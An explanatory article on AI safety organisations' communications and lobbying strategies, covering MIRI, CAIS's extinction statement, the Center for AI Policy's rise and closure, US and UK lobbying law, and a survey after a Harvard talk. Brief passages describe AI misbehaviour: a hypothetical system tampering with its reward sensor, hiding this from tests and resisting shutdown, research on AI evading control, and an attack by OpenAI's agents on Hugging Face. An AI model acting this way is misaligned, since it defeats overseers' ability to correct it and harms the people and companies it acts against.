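# Communications and direct policy outreach as strategies for AI safety organisations

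## What communications and direct outreach are, and how safety organisations came to them

AI safety organisations are research institutes, advocacy groups and funders that try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. They can spend their money on research, communications or direct outreach. Much of the research is on how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Communications is paid work to explain AI risk to people outside the field through the press, video, books, advertising and social media. Direct outreach means contacting specific decision-makers, such as a member of parliament or the head of an AI company, to inform them and ask for something. For most of the field's history, research took priority over the other two.

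The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would make it more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of giving such systems goals acceptable to humans. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy. PauseAI organises activists, and ControlAI briefs legislators individually. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a major priority in 2016.

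### The basic terms

Parents who want a pedestrian crossing outside a school are doing communications work when they put leaflets through doors, and direct outreach when two of them meet their councillor. The ask is the specific action they request in the leaflet or meeting, such as "vote for the crossing on Tuesday"; "care more about children" is too vague to be an ask. Lobbying is narrower than outreach because it means trying to influence specific legislation, so the parents are lobbying only once there is a proposal to vote on. US tax law distinguishes direct lobbying, which is aimed at legislators, from grassroots lobbying, which asks the public to contact them, as when the parents tell their neighbours to ring the councillor. American charities have to keep track of what counts as lobbying because their tax status limits how much of it they may do. MIRI is one of these charities, and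 it works with organisations whose legal forms leave them freer to advocate.

Other terms concern whether any of this works. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not what they think of it. Every neighbour may favour the crossing and still vote on local taxes. If the parents brief twenty councillors and five then vote as requested, their conversion rate is 25 per cent, though the five might have voted that way anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the parents' efforts, which nobody can observe directly. But the parents can estimate the treatment effect, the difference a leaflet made, by drawing lots to decide which streets get one and then comparing support in the two sets of streets. Expected value weights each possible outcome by its probability, so a one-in-five chance of preventing ten injuries is worth two injuries prevented.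 Marginal value is what the next leaflet adds, which may be very little once every house has had three.

### What the organisations warn of and what they ask for

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have outperformed humans this way for decades, but only at chess. The organisations warn that companies are trying to build the general version before anyone knows how to control it. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky illustrated the difficulty with a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A far more capable system with access to the world outside the game could find that the surest way to maximise its score is to tamper with the sensor that reports it and then keep people from switching the system off. Tests might never reveal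 this, since a system confined to a test has no such option. The most extreme concern is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. People who share this concern disagree widely about how likely it is. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, though likely enough to matter given the stakes. MIRI's leaders wrote in 2024 that they expected extinction unless governments intervened.

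The policies that safety organisations ask for vary as much as the estimates. The more modest requests include protection for employees who report dangers and transparency laws that require AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. MIRI goes further and wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decide they must. Its preferred policy is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computing-heavy stage in which a model learns. MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand far better what they are making, but would count it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI.

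### The early reluctance

For years the AI safety field mostly kept its discussions among researchers, executives and policymakers it already knew, according to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Some of the reasons are old. In a draft book chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, a view that gives little encouragement to public campaigns. He also cautioned that any plan that depends on winning over a majority takes enormous effort and a good deal of luck, and that history books mislead on this point because they dwell on the movements that succeeded.

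Ten years later, Karnofsky gave a funder's reasons for caution about publicity. He believed attempts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to crude and inaccurate press coverage. Such coverage could lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He thought regulating the AI of 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, since it would slow systems that did much good and posed few dangers, or drive the work underground or abroad. He even hesitated to pay people to study misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to their subject. His own enquiries only partly supported his fear of hostile researchers. He and his colleagues requested 35 conversations with AI researchers, had 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent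 people they took for sceptics declined to talk.

People in the field also feared that publicity would start a race. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller that warned about advanced AI, and according to Transformer it was part of the motive for founding OpenAI. This is a single case, and OpenAI's founders had other motives, but it suggests that raising the alarm can do harm.

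By 2022, many of the people worried about AI were friends and colleagues of the people building it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), compared this to oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised Alexander's reasons for keeping this arrangement: campaigning would slow the careful companies and let the reckless ones get ahead, worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and the companies' goodwill was worth keeping for safety's sake. She also listed reasons she had heard elsewhere, including that it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors of the risk, let alone the public.

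Grace thought the field was applying a double standard, because people who had spent some fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine dismissed political coordination as too ambitious. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, such as human cloning and nuclear energy, and that US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades although the disease kills some 500,000 people a year. Her examples show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could bring it about on purpose, in a few years, against companies with a great deal of money at stake.

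A less flattering explanation is that the field had hardly anyone to do the work. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that the field had been tiny, that its researchers had no particular talent for talking to people, and that any media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. Another remembered that the field's thinkers had very little faith in public debate and sometimes actively discouraged people who wanted to try it. A third disagreed that the field had been unprepared, and credited twenty years of groundwork for the sympathetic hearing the subject was by then receiving. These commenters were relying on memory and had a stake in the answer.

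### The opening of 2023 and the statement on extinction risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, three weeks before Grace's essay appeared, and events soon tested the claim that nobody could be convinced. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many others signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. At a forum in the US Senate later that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom, while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI's chief executive, who attended, wrote that the institute would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

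On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that advocates have cited ever since. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), CAIS explained that it kept the statement brief because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up the discussion. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

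Who signed the statement mattered more than how many people did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia signed too. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. No leader from Meta signed, and IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted the absence of Yann LeCun, Meta's head of AI research, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

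The list of signatories was valuable for direct outreach, because an advocate could now tell a lawmaker that the people building the technology shared the concern. The developers' involvement also drew suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times raised the possibility of a marketing ploy in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The sentence they signed didn't call for any specific policy, so a signatory could endorse it and still oppose every law later proposed in its name. That probably helps explain why so many rivals signed.

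Advocacy then grew quickly. MIRI moved policy and communications ahead of research, new groups set out to organise voters, and an eight-week programme called the Frame Fellowship began to train video creators to explain AI risk. Protests stayed small. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Advocacy also brought risks that research had not. CAIS hired the broadcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. In April 2026 police arrested a man for throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house; he had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Opponents also organised through Leading the Future, a network of political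 committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, which has reported raising over $75 million.

### Three routes from a message to a policy

A message can influence policy through voters, lawmakers or the leaders of AI companies, and each route requires different staff and spending.

Communications work has to persuade voters that the risk is real, then make it matter enough to them that politicians expect to gain or lose votes over it. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have both. American voters' very unfavourable view of AI gives him an opening, but in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy and Sherman would therefore begin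 with jobs, children and data centres and build towards concern about extinction. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement built on those first concerns would end up dropping extinction risk from any legislation it won. He also fears that a clumsy campaign would waste the field's two best assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague goodwill towards regulation.

Direct outreach to lawmakers does not require persuading millions of people. The US Congress has 535 voting members, and any one of them can introduce a bill or question an executive at a hearing. Advocates still have to convince the member that the risk is real and deserves time that could go to other causes, and the member then has to find colleagues who agree. If voters are indifferent, members have little reason to maintain their support when the industry pushes back. Lisa Thiergart, who dissented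 from MIRI's change of course, doubted that philosophical arguments would work at all. She wanted technical and preferably empirical work, written for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers inside the companies, and she expected more from the companies than from regulation over the following one to three years.

Company leaders can change what they build without waiting for a law, and lawmakers listen to them. Some people in the field have joined AI companies partly to advise those who make the major decisions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts, including Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI. He thought this closeness made it hard for outsiders to trust the movement's stated motives, because it looks so much like the pursuit of power. Sherman prefers pressure to advice and wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, which involves customers,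 workers and investors. Competition limits both approaches, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The marchers of March 2026 therefore asked each company to commit to a pause if all the others do.

In late 2026, safety organisations are active on all three routes, but none of the routes has produced a binding limit on how capable an AI system may become. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin credits two events with building the most support in Congress: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. He expects the Congress elected in November 2026 to be more likely to take major action on AI, and sees majorities in both parties for tighter export controls and perhaps for compulsory incident reports.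 However, President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin, who favours strict rules, doubts that those votes exist for anything strong enough to slow the leading companies, although the companies have been asking for more time. He guesses that winning those votes will take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack, and that the slogan afterwards will be "ban superintelligence".

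## Deciding whether to hire communications and advocacy staff

If another shock moves Congress, the organisations that benefit most will be those whose staff already know the right offices and have a bill ready. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington, believes the field missed a chance like this in the spring of 2023. Warnings from Bengio and Altman had alarmed Congress, but the safety organisations had no concrete policy to offer and no network of advocates to promote one. In 2025, with CAIP almost out of money, he argued in a series of posts that the field should move much of its staff from research into advocacy, by which he meant both direct outreach and public campaigning. CAIP closed soon afterwards. It is the best-documented attempt to follow his advice, and people who knew it well still disagree about why it failed.

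### The case for moving staff into advocacy

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his summary of the series, Green-Lowe wrote that good ideas for governing AI aren't "self-spreading or self-enacting". Someone has to turn them into a draft law and take it to lawmakers, who then have to pass it. He ranked work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, persuading lawmakers is one, drafting a bill is two, and commenting on another person's proposal is three. General theory, such as a paper cataloguing the risks of openly released models, is four or more steps away and has no effect if any later step fails. He would put perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field's people on drafting and most of the others on advocacy.

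The reasoning is that support staff are worth more when they have more people to support, just as a surveyor helps a building crew of a thousand far more than a crew of two. Green-Lowe also thought much of the knowledge Congress lacked was basic. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices, some of them belonging to Judiciary Committee members, that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover employees of AI developers. The following April, the director of a member's district office asked him for something that explained what a data centre is.

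He counted the people doing each job using the websites and LinkedIn pages of US organisations that work on governing AI. He classed "fellows" and "policy analysts" as researchers, and "communications directors" and "government relations associates" as advocates. He left out technical researchers, government employees and CAIP's own ten staff. His totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. Researchers talk to officials too, but he calculated that if they all gave a tenth of their time to advocacy and were half as effective as professionals, the ratio would still be almost three to one. Some of the organisations like to keep a low profile, so he offered the list only to people with a good reason to see it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how he sorted people. Job titles are also a crude guide at institutes such as RAND, where some researchers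 work closely with officials.

By Green-Lowe's figures, one person moving from research to advocacy would add 1.8 per cent to the number of advocates and take 0.5 per cent from the number of researchers. If results depend on the two multiplied together, as the example of the surveyor implies, the move is worthwhile unless a one per cent gain in research is worth more than 3.6 times as much as a one per cent gain in advocacy. That is a lot for a defender of research to claim. But this holds only if former researchers are as good at advocacy as existing advocates, and Green-Lowe thinks the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, which few researchers are. If former researchers are half as good, the threshold falls to 1.8. Counting advocates also leaves out the harm done by one who puts an office off the subject altogether.

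A reader objected that any field should generate many more ideas than it writes up, and then filter them. Green-Lowe agreed, and said he didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts. But he opposed spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafts, because having an idea should be the quick part. He also accepts that research deserved priority ten years ago, when the field was new.

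### Why funders set a high bar

Failed advocacy can make matters worse, whereas failed research usually just wastes money. Funders worry most that advocacy will turn AI safety into a partisan cause. There are already signs of this. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that money pouring into the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or to resist. She thinks this weakens the response to AI's effects on civil rights. Another worry is that Congress might pass a bad law and keep it, since it has historically repealed fewer than one law outright every two years. Some funders also fear that weak groups will use up staffers' limited time and prevent stronger groups from getting meetings.

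CAIP's defenders answered these criticisms. They argued that a bill can include an expiry date. They also said AI was going to become a political issue anyway, so the question is whether careful advocates make the split better or worse. And a staffer or member who finds one event interesting may well come to the next, as Representative Bill Foster did after touring a CAIP exhibition of AI risks. These replies are reasonable, but the last relies on a single example, and none of them helps a funder tell a careful advocate from a careless one.

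There is a case for putting research first even without the risk of harm. One reader who accepted most of Green-Lowe's argument still thought that the field lacked good enough answers, and that how much this matters depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. An early law based on a poor idea would be a serious mistake if dangerous AI is twenty years away, but a mediocre law may be the only kind available if it is three years away. Because this disagreement depends on timing, a better count of job titles would not settle it.

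Funders have backed some advocates. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that received large grants from Open Philanthropy for its lobbying and charitable work. Commenters on *Stop donating to AI safety research* named five groups, including the Center for a New American Security, that received policy grants above $1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. One commenter believed that all five were charities, which may do only limited lobbying. A former CAIP research fellow estimated that direct advocacy receives about 2.5 per cent of AI safety spending, or $20 million of some $800 million a year, but said the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent because many grants never become public.

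### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the founding team then left. Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, ended up managing the organisation and recruiting its staff while still writing its model bill. He also wrote all its funding applications until October 2024. CAIP averaged about six full-time posts and reached its full strength of ten only in January 2025.

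CAIP wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI models and to create a small government office that could block a model's release if its audit was inadequate. CAIP wrote the bill itself, releasing the first version in April 2024 and a second a year later with less bureaucracy, to suit Republicans. The bill would also have made the government track large purchases of AI chips so that it could enforce a pause if it ever wanted to. CAIP did not ask for a pause or a ban because, in its experience, staffers met that request with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

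By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events, and journalists had quoted it in 46 articles and broadcasts. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only organisation to endorse one that offered $5 million to develop customer screening for synthetic DNA sales. Unlike a charity, it could endorse candidates, and it backed two for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to AI executives about their security commitments in wording similar to CAIP's questionnaire.

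These are respectable results for six people, but their impact is hard to judge. The former research fellow said of it, "we don't really know". Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the staffers responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. Since 406 meetings is fewer than one for each member of Congress, this can be true only of a fairly small number of offices. He saw it as a good sign that senior staff came back to ask for advice, and hoped they would do so again after a disaster, but CAIP closed before anyone could find out whether they would.

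CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year for its ten staff, or $160,000 each. At that rate, six positions over nearly two years cost roughly $1.8 million, or about $4,500 per meeting if none of that cost is assigned to CAIP's other work. In 2024 several donors had promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed 80 hours to recruit someone and one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary, so he hired as fast as he could find suitable people. Then funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and several others turned CAIP down. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month.

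According to Green-Lowe, none of these funders gave him a specific criticism he could act on. Some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. He blamed the funders' lack of expertise. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after its final refusal. A reader of his appeal suspected that funders avoid groups that might slow down AI companies in which they or their friends hold stakes, but admitted having no proof. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and still funded CAIP.

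The research fellow began with a similar view but partly abandoned it. People who knew the funders said CAIP itself was mostly to blame, and other advocacy groups were raising money without visible difficulty. The usual criticism was that CAIP had hired too fast. It lacked technical expertise and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and a reorganisation only partly fixed these problems. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. One person who left had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, and was also unenthusiastic about the team.

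Another commenter thought outsiders should trust the funders, who could see the case CAIP made for itself and knew things others didn't, such as whom it had offended. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it gives an advocacy group no way to learn from a refusal. The evidence of weak hiring is better than the evidence of bias, because it comes from a former employee with no reason to invent it. But weak hiring doesn't explain why the same donors had been so easily satisfied a year earlier.

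### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made the move that Green-Lowe recommends, with more money and a far more radical demand. An ambitious research programme it ran in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, according to an employee who still thinks it was the right bet. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, which governments would have to order, and its leaders expected political bargaining to reduce any bill to a weak compromise unless policymakers understood the danger themselves. The institute therefore took up policy and communications, along with technical governance research, which includes work on how governments could verify a halt.

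MIRI also ignored advice to be diplomatic. Its communications manager wrote that many people in other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but expressed weaker views in public, which left room for someone to speak bluntly. MIRI accepts that it may receive fewer invitations in the short term as a result. It decided to leave protests and demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour to others, and to look for a spokesperson besides Yudkowsky, who already had little time to spare.

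MIRI thinks its communications staff don't need to be researchers, because the questions people ask don't require research expertise. The team has a list of the couple of dozen questions it hears most often from the press and the public, and most are about as basic as why nobody can just unplug a dangerous AI. Recruiting has still been slow, because few people were first-rate writers who would use only valid arguments and who shared MIRI's outlook. MIRI suspects that it is easier to teach a good writer about AI risk than to teach someone already convinced of the risk to write well. One recruit, who had taught high school English for nineteen years, admitted six months into the job that the team's output had been disappointing, because the team was struggling to apply its strict standards to writing for people who won't read dense prose.

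MIRI doesn't need its researchers to answer reporters, but its chief executive, its president Nate Soares and the researchers on its governance team have handled most of its contact with policymakers and national security staff. An organisation that plans to hire one person to deal with both reporters and officials should take this into account.

At the end of 2025, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time members, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, with most of the rest going to running the institute. It says its conversations with policymakers have become more productive and that several members of Congress told it a book by Yudkowsky and Soares had influenced them, but it thinks it is too early for confident conclusions. When a potential donor asked for a list of past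 projects with their costs and results, an employee replied that MIRI suits donors who will pay for varied experiments, many of which fail. Late in 2025, well over a year after changing strategy, MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

### What the staff do and what they cost

FAR.AI, a research institute in Berkeley with more than 20 staff, advertised for a head of communications with at least eight years' experience, at a salary of $140,000 to $200,000. The hire would lead two specialists, place articles in major newspapers, run the social media accounts, correct misconceptions quickly and deal directly with decision-makers in government and industry. FAR.AI planned to give the division more than $1 million a year, so the salary would be at most a fifth of the budget. Much of the rest would have to pay for the other team members, outside firms and paid campaigns.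 An organisation that budgets only for the salary would have no money for these.

CAIP, by contrast, spent more than 90 per cent of its money on pay and health insurance, and 3 per cent on events. It had two lobbyists to cover every member of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe argued that lobbyists need support from a policy expert, a technical expert, a communications director, a volunteer organiser and someone to deal with the leaders of other interest groups. When CAIP left some of these posts empty, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented, or who had seen its bill, and it had no good answer. In 2024 it tried offering lower salaries, but the candidates it attracted had "serious and obvious problems".

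His argument implies that a serious lobbying operation has a minimum size, and that an operation half that size may achieve much less than half as much. But he was explaining why he could not cut his staff, so one would expect him to argue this. CAIP also had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year and still got into congressional offices, although most of its meetings came in its second year.

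### The survey of existential-risk organisations

Few organisations are as deliberate about communications as MIRI. A researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund interviewed 31 representatives of organisations in the United States, Britain and the European Union that work on threats to human survival. Most of the organisations worked mainly on AI, and the interviews covered how well organisations communicate. The researcher promised confidentiality and published no breakdown of the sample, so readers cannot tell whether the organisations that communicated poorly were the small ones. A minority of interviewees said firmly that the real problem was that organisations communicated too little, but the study could not check this.

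Only a minority of the organisations had a clear communications plan with a defined audience and a way to tell whether it was working. When asked whom they wanted to reach, many of the others described reasonably intelligent and well-educated adults, a group that includes most newspaper readers. Organisations that were vague about their overall goals were also vague about communications. Many gave the work to untrained staff whose main job was something else. Some interviewees thought colleagues disliked planned communication because they saw it as the opposite of seeking the truth. Hardly any organisations could afford to test their messages properly, so many tried them on friends and relatives.

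These are people's accounts of their own organisations, and communications staff have an interest in saying that the field neglects communications. The admission about friends and relatives is more convincing because it is embarrassing.

### Whether good candidates are scarce

Many interviewees described a shortage of skilled people. The researcher thought the organisations had partly created it, since they advertised mostly within their own networks, demanded commitment to the cause and put applicants through an unusual number of tests. FAR.AI's process had a screening call, a test task, interviews, a full-day assessment and possibly a work trial, though it said it would consider people from unconventional backgrounds.

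One reader replied that communications is among the hardest jobs to give to an outsider, because someone who only half understands the subject will distort it in small, frustrating ways. The researcher answered that this depends on who supplies the content. If researchers write the findings and a professional decides how to present them, an outsider may do better than an insider, since insiders no longer notice their own jargon. The risk is greater if the outsider also has to work out what to say.

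The shortage seems more real for lobbyists. Most AI safety advocates have ten or more years' experience, and in 2025 no fellowship led directly into advocacy, while researchers had more than ten. Funders want to see a track record before they pay for an advocate, but nobody can build one without funding. CAIP tried to get round this by hiring both experienced Washington staff and people who knew AI safety, and having the two groups teach each other. Green-Lowe reported excellent progress, but his former colleague remembered gaps in technical expertise and people in the wrong jobs.

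### Alternatives to a permanent hire

Training the researchers is the cheapest option, and it suits organisations that get only a few requests a year from journalists or officials. Several organisations in the survey had trouble finding suitable courses or paying for them. Green-Lowe doubts that part-time advocates ever become good at advocacy. Someone who meets officials every week sees which explanation works and improves it, while a researcher who visits twice a year has barely started to learn when Congress turns to other issues. A permanent team can also justify an office near the Capitol and costly subscriptions, such as a directory of congressional staffers arranged by committee.

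Using contractors or agencies is a compromise between hiring staff and not hiring. Some organisations in the survey were very satisfied with their contractors, but others found that choosing and briefing a new one each time took up the hours they had hoped to save. The researcher suggested a shared agency to run focus groups and surveys for many organisations at once. This would suit work that each organisation needs only occasionally and none can afford alone, but it is less suited to relationships with lawmakers, which stay with the person who built them.

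An organisation can also pay people who already have an audience. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to study how AI systems evade human control. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such research had since become plentiful and that the field now needed people to explain it to everyone else. The Frame Fellowship requires its video creators to devote 60 per cent of their output during the fellowship to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Over a year, that would roughly equal FAR.AI's whole communications budget. ControlAI has found that creators reach far more people than its own channel does. But creators form their own opinions, and Hank Green, who made a sponsored video for ControlAI, told the Inquirer he leaned towards thinking it "silly"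 that AI would kill everyone.

### How legal form limits lobbying

An American charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code, may lobby as long as this is not a "substantial" part of what it does. The law doesn't define the word. To avoid the uncertainty, most charities can file a short form that puts them under section 501(h), which sets a limit in dollars. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission works out its limit like this:

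- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 is $100,000
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000 is $75,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000 is $50,000
- 5 per cent of the last $500,000 is $25,000

The charity can spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter, $62,500, can go on grassroots lobbying. The overall limit is capped at $1 million for even the largest charities. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and can lose its exemption if it exceeds the limit by more than half over a four-year period. Since rules change and the definitions are technical, a charity should confirm its figures with the Internal Revenue Service before it hires.

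At CAIP's cost per head, $250,000 pays for about one and a half full-time lobbyists. That allows for more work than it seems to, because much of what an AI safety organisation does isn't legally lobbying. A video about extinction risk that mentions no legislation doesn't count, and neither does a meeting with the head of an AI company. Teaching a senator's staff how AI models work doesn't count either, unless someone states a view on a particular bill, in which case the cost of the meeting counts, including preparation time.

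A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, the form CAIP took, can spend all its money on lobbying. However, its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations and other charitable funds cannot easily give to it. CAIP's former research fellow estimated very roughly that this rules out 38 per cent of American giving. Larger organisations often run both a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. British charities have no percentage limit on lobbying. Under the rules for England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if this serves its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or only ever do political work. A research charity in London could therefore hire a parliamentary officer fairly freely, while a group whose whole aim is a statutory ban on superintelligence would probably have to take another form.

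| | US charity, 501(c)(3) | US 501(c)(4) | Charity in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited, by a sliding scale under 501(h) | Unlimited if it serves the organisation's purpose | No fixed limit, but only in support of a charitable purpose |
| Backing a candidate | Forbidden | Allowed as a secondary activity | Forbidden |
| Tax relief for donors | Yes | No | Yes |

### When a hire makes sense

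A communications hire is most likely to help an organisation that already knows who it wants to reach and what it wants them to do. The survey suggests that vague goals lead to vague communications, and a newcomer will struggle to clarify those goals. If the job is to present other people's findings, the organisation can recruit from journalism or public relations and teach the subject. Knowledge of AI risk matters more when the new person has to decide what to say, and the search will then take longer.

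An advocate also needs something to ask for, preferably a draft bill, and a colleague who can answer technical questions. If another group is already making the same request to the same offices, one more advocate adds little. CAIP's strongest argument to donors was that very few organisations were asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. Funding should also last as long as the work does, because Congress may ignore a subject for years and a group that closes in the meantime loses the relationships it has built. MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve, while CAIP had enough for about five weeks when it appealed for help.

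A small research group can test the demand for advocacy work before it hires anyone. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers who have spent four weeks on a paper spend another eight hours getting it to someone with the authority to act on it. They should then ask what that official will do differently, such as asking a question at a hearing or sponsoring a bill. If the eight hours achieve nothing, the group should find out why before paying someone to do the same work full time. If they lead to more meetings than the researchers can attend, the group has work for an advocate.

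## Choosing a message for people outside the field

An organisation with communications staff has to decide what they will tell the public. MIRI and ControlAI think they should say plainly that AI could kill everyone, and ControlAI is just as direct with lawmakers. Other people who share that fear think the message leaves most listeners unmoved, and would talk first about lost jobs and children's attachment to chatbots. Each side has a theory of how people respond and some supporting data, but little of the data comes from controlled experiments, and the largest of those experiments was designed to answer a different question.

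### Speaking plainly about extinction

MIRI bases its message on the policy it wants, an international halt to AI development. A voter worried about how chatbots affect teenagers may want age checks, but that worry gives her no reason to support a halt. MIRI believes that only the full message, including the risk of extinction, can motivate such a drastic measure. It also thinks audiences are weary of political performance and can tell when someone is manipulating them. If that is right, staff who expect extinction but campaign on unemployment risk losing the trust of listeners who discover their real worry.

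MIRI hopes to reach policymakers and their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and enough of the public that elected officials feel some pressure. It thinks even an unpopular proposal helps if it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. It doesn't expect to persuade most recognised AI experts, though it keeps arguing with technical people because they will hold it to a high standard. MIRI bases this strategy on political reasoning rather than measurement, and conceded in 2024 that it found the effects of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews hard to measure.

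In March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience questioned him for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people thought before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range.

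Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most of them, 54 people, gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 statement on extinction, rose from 73 to 85 per cent. How much people had already heard about the subject made a large difference to their estimates:

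| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

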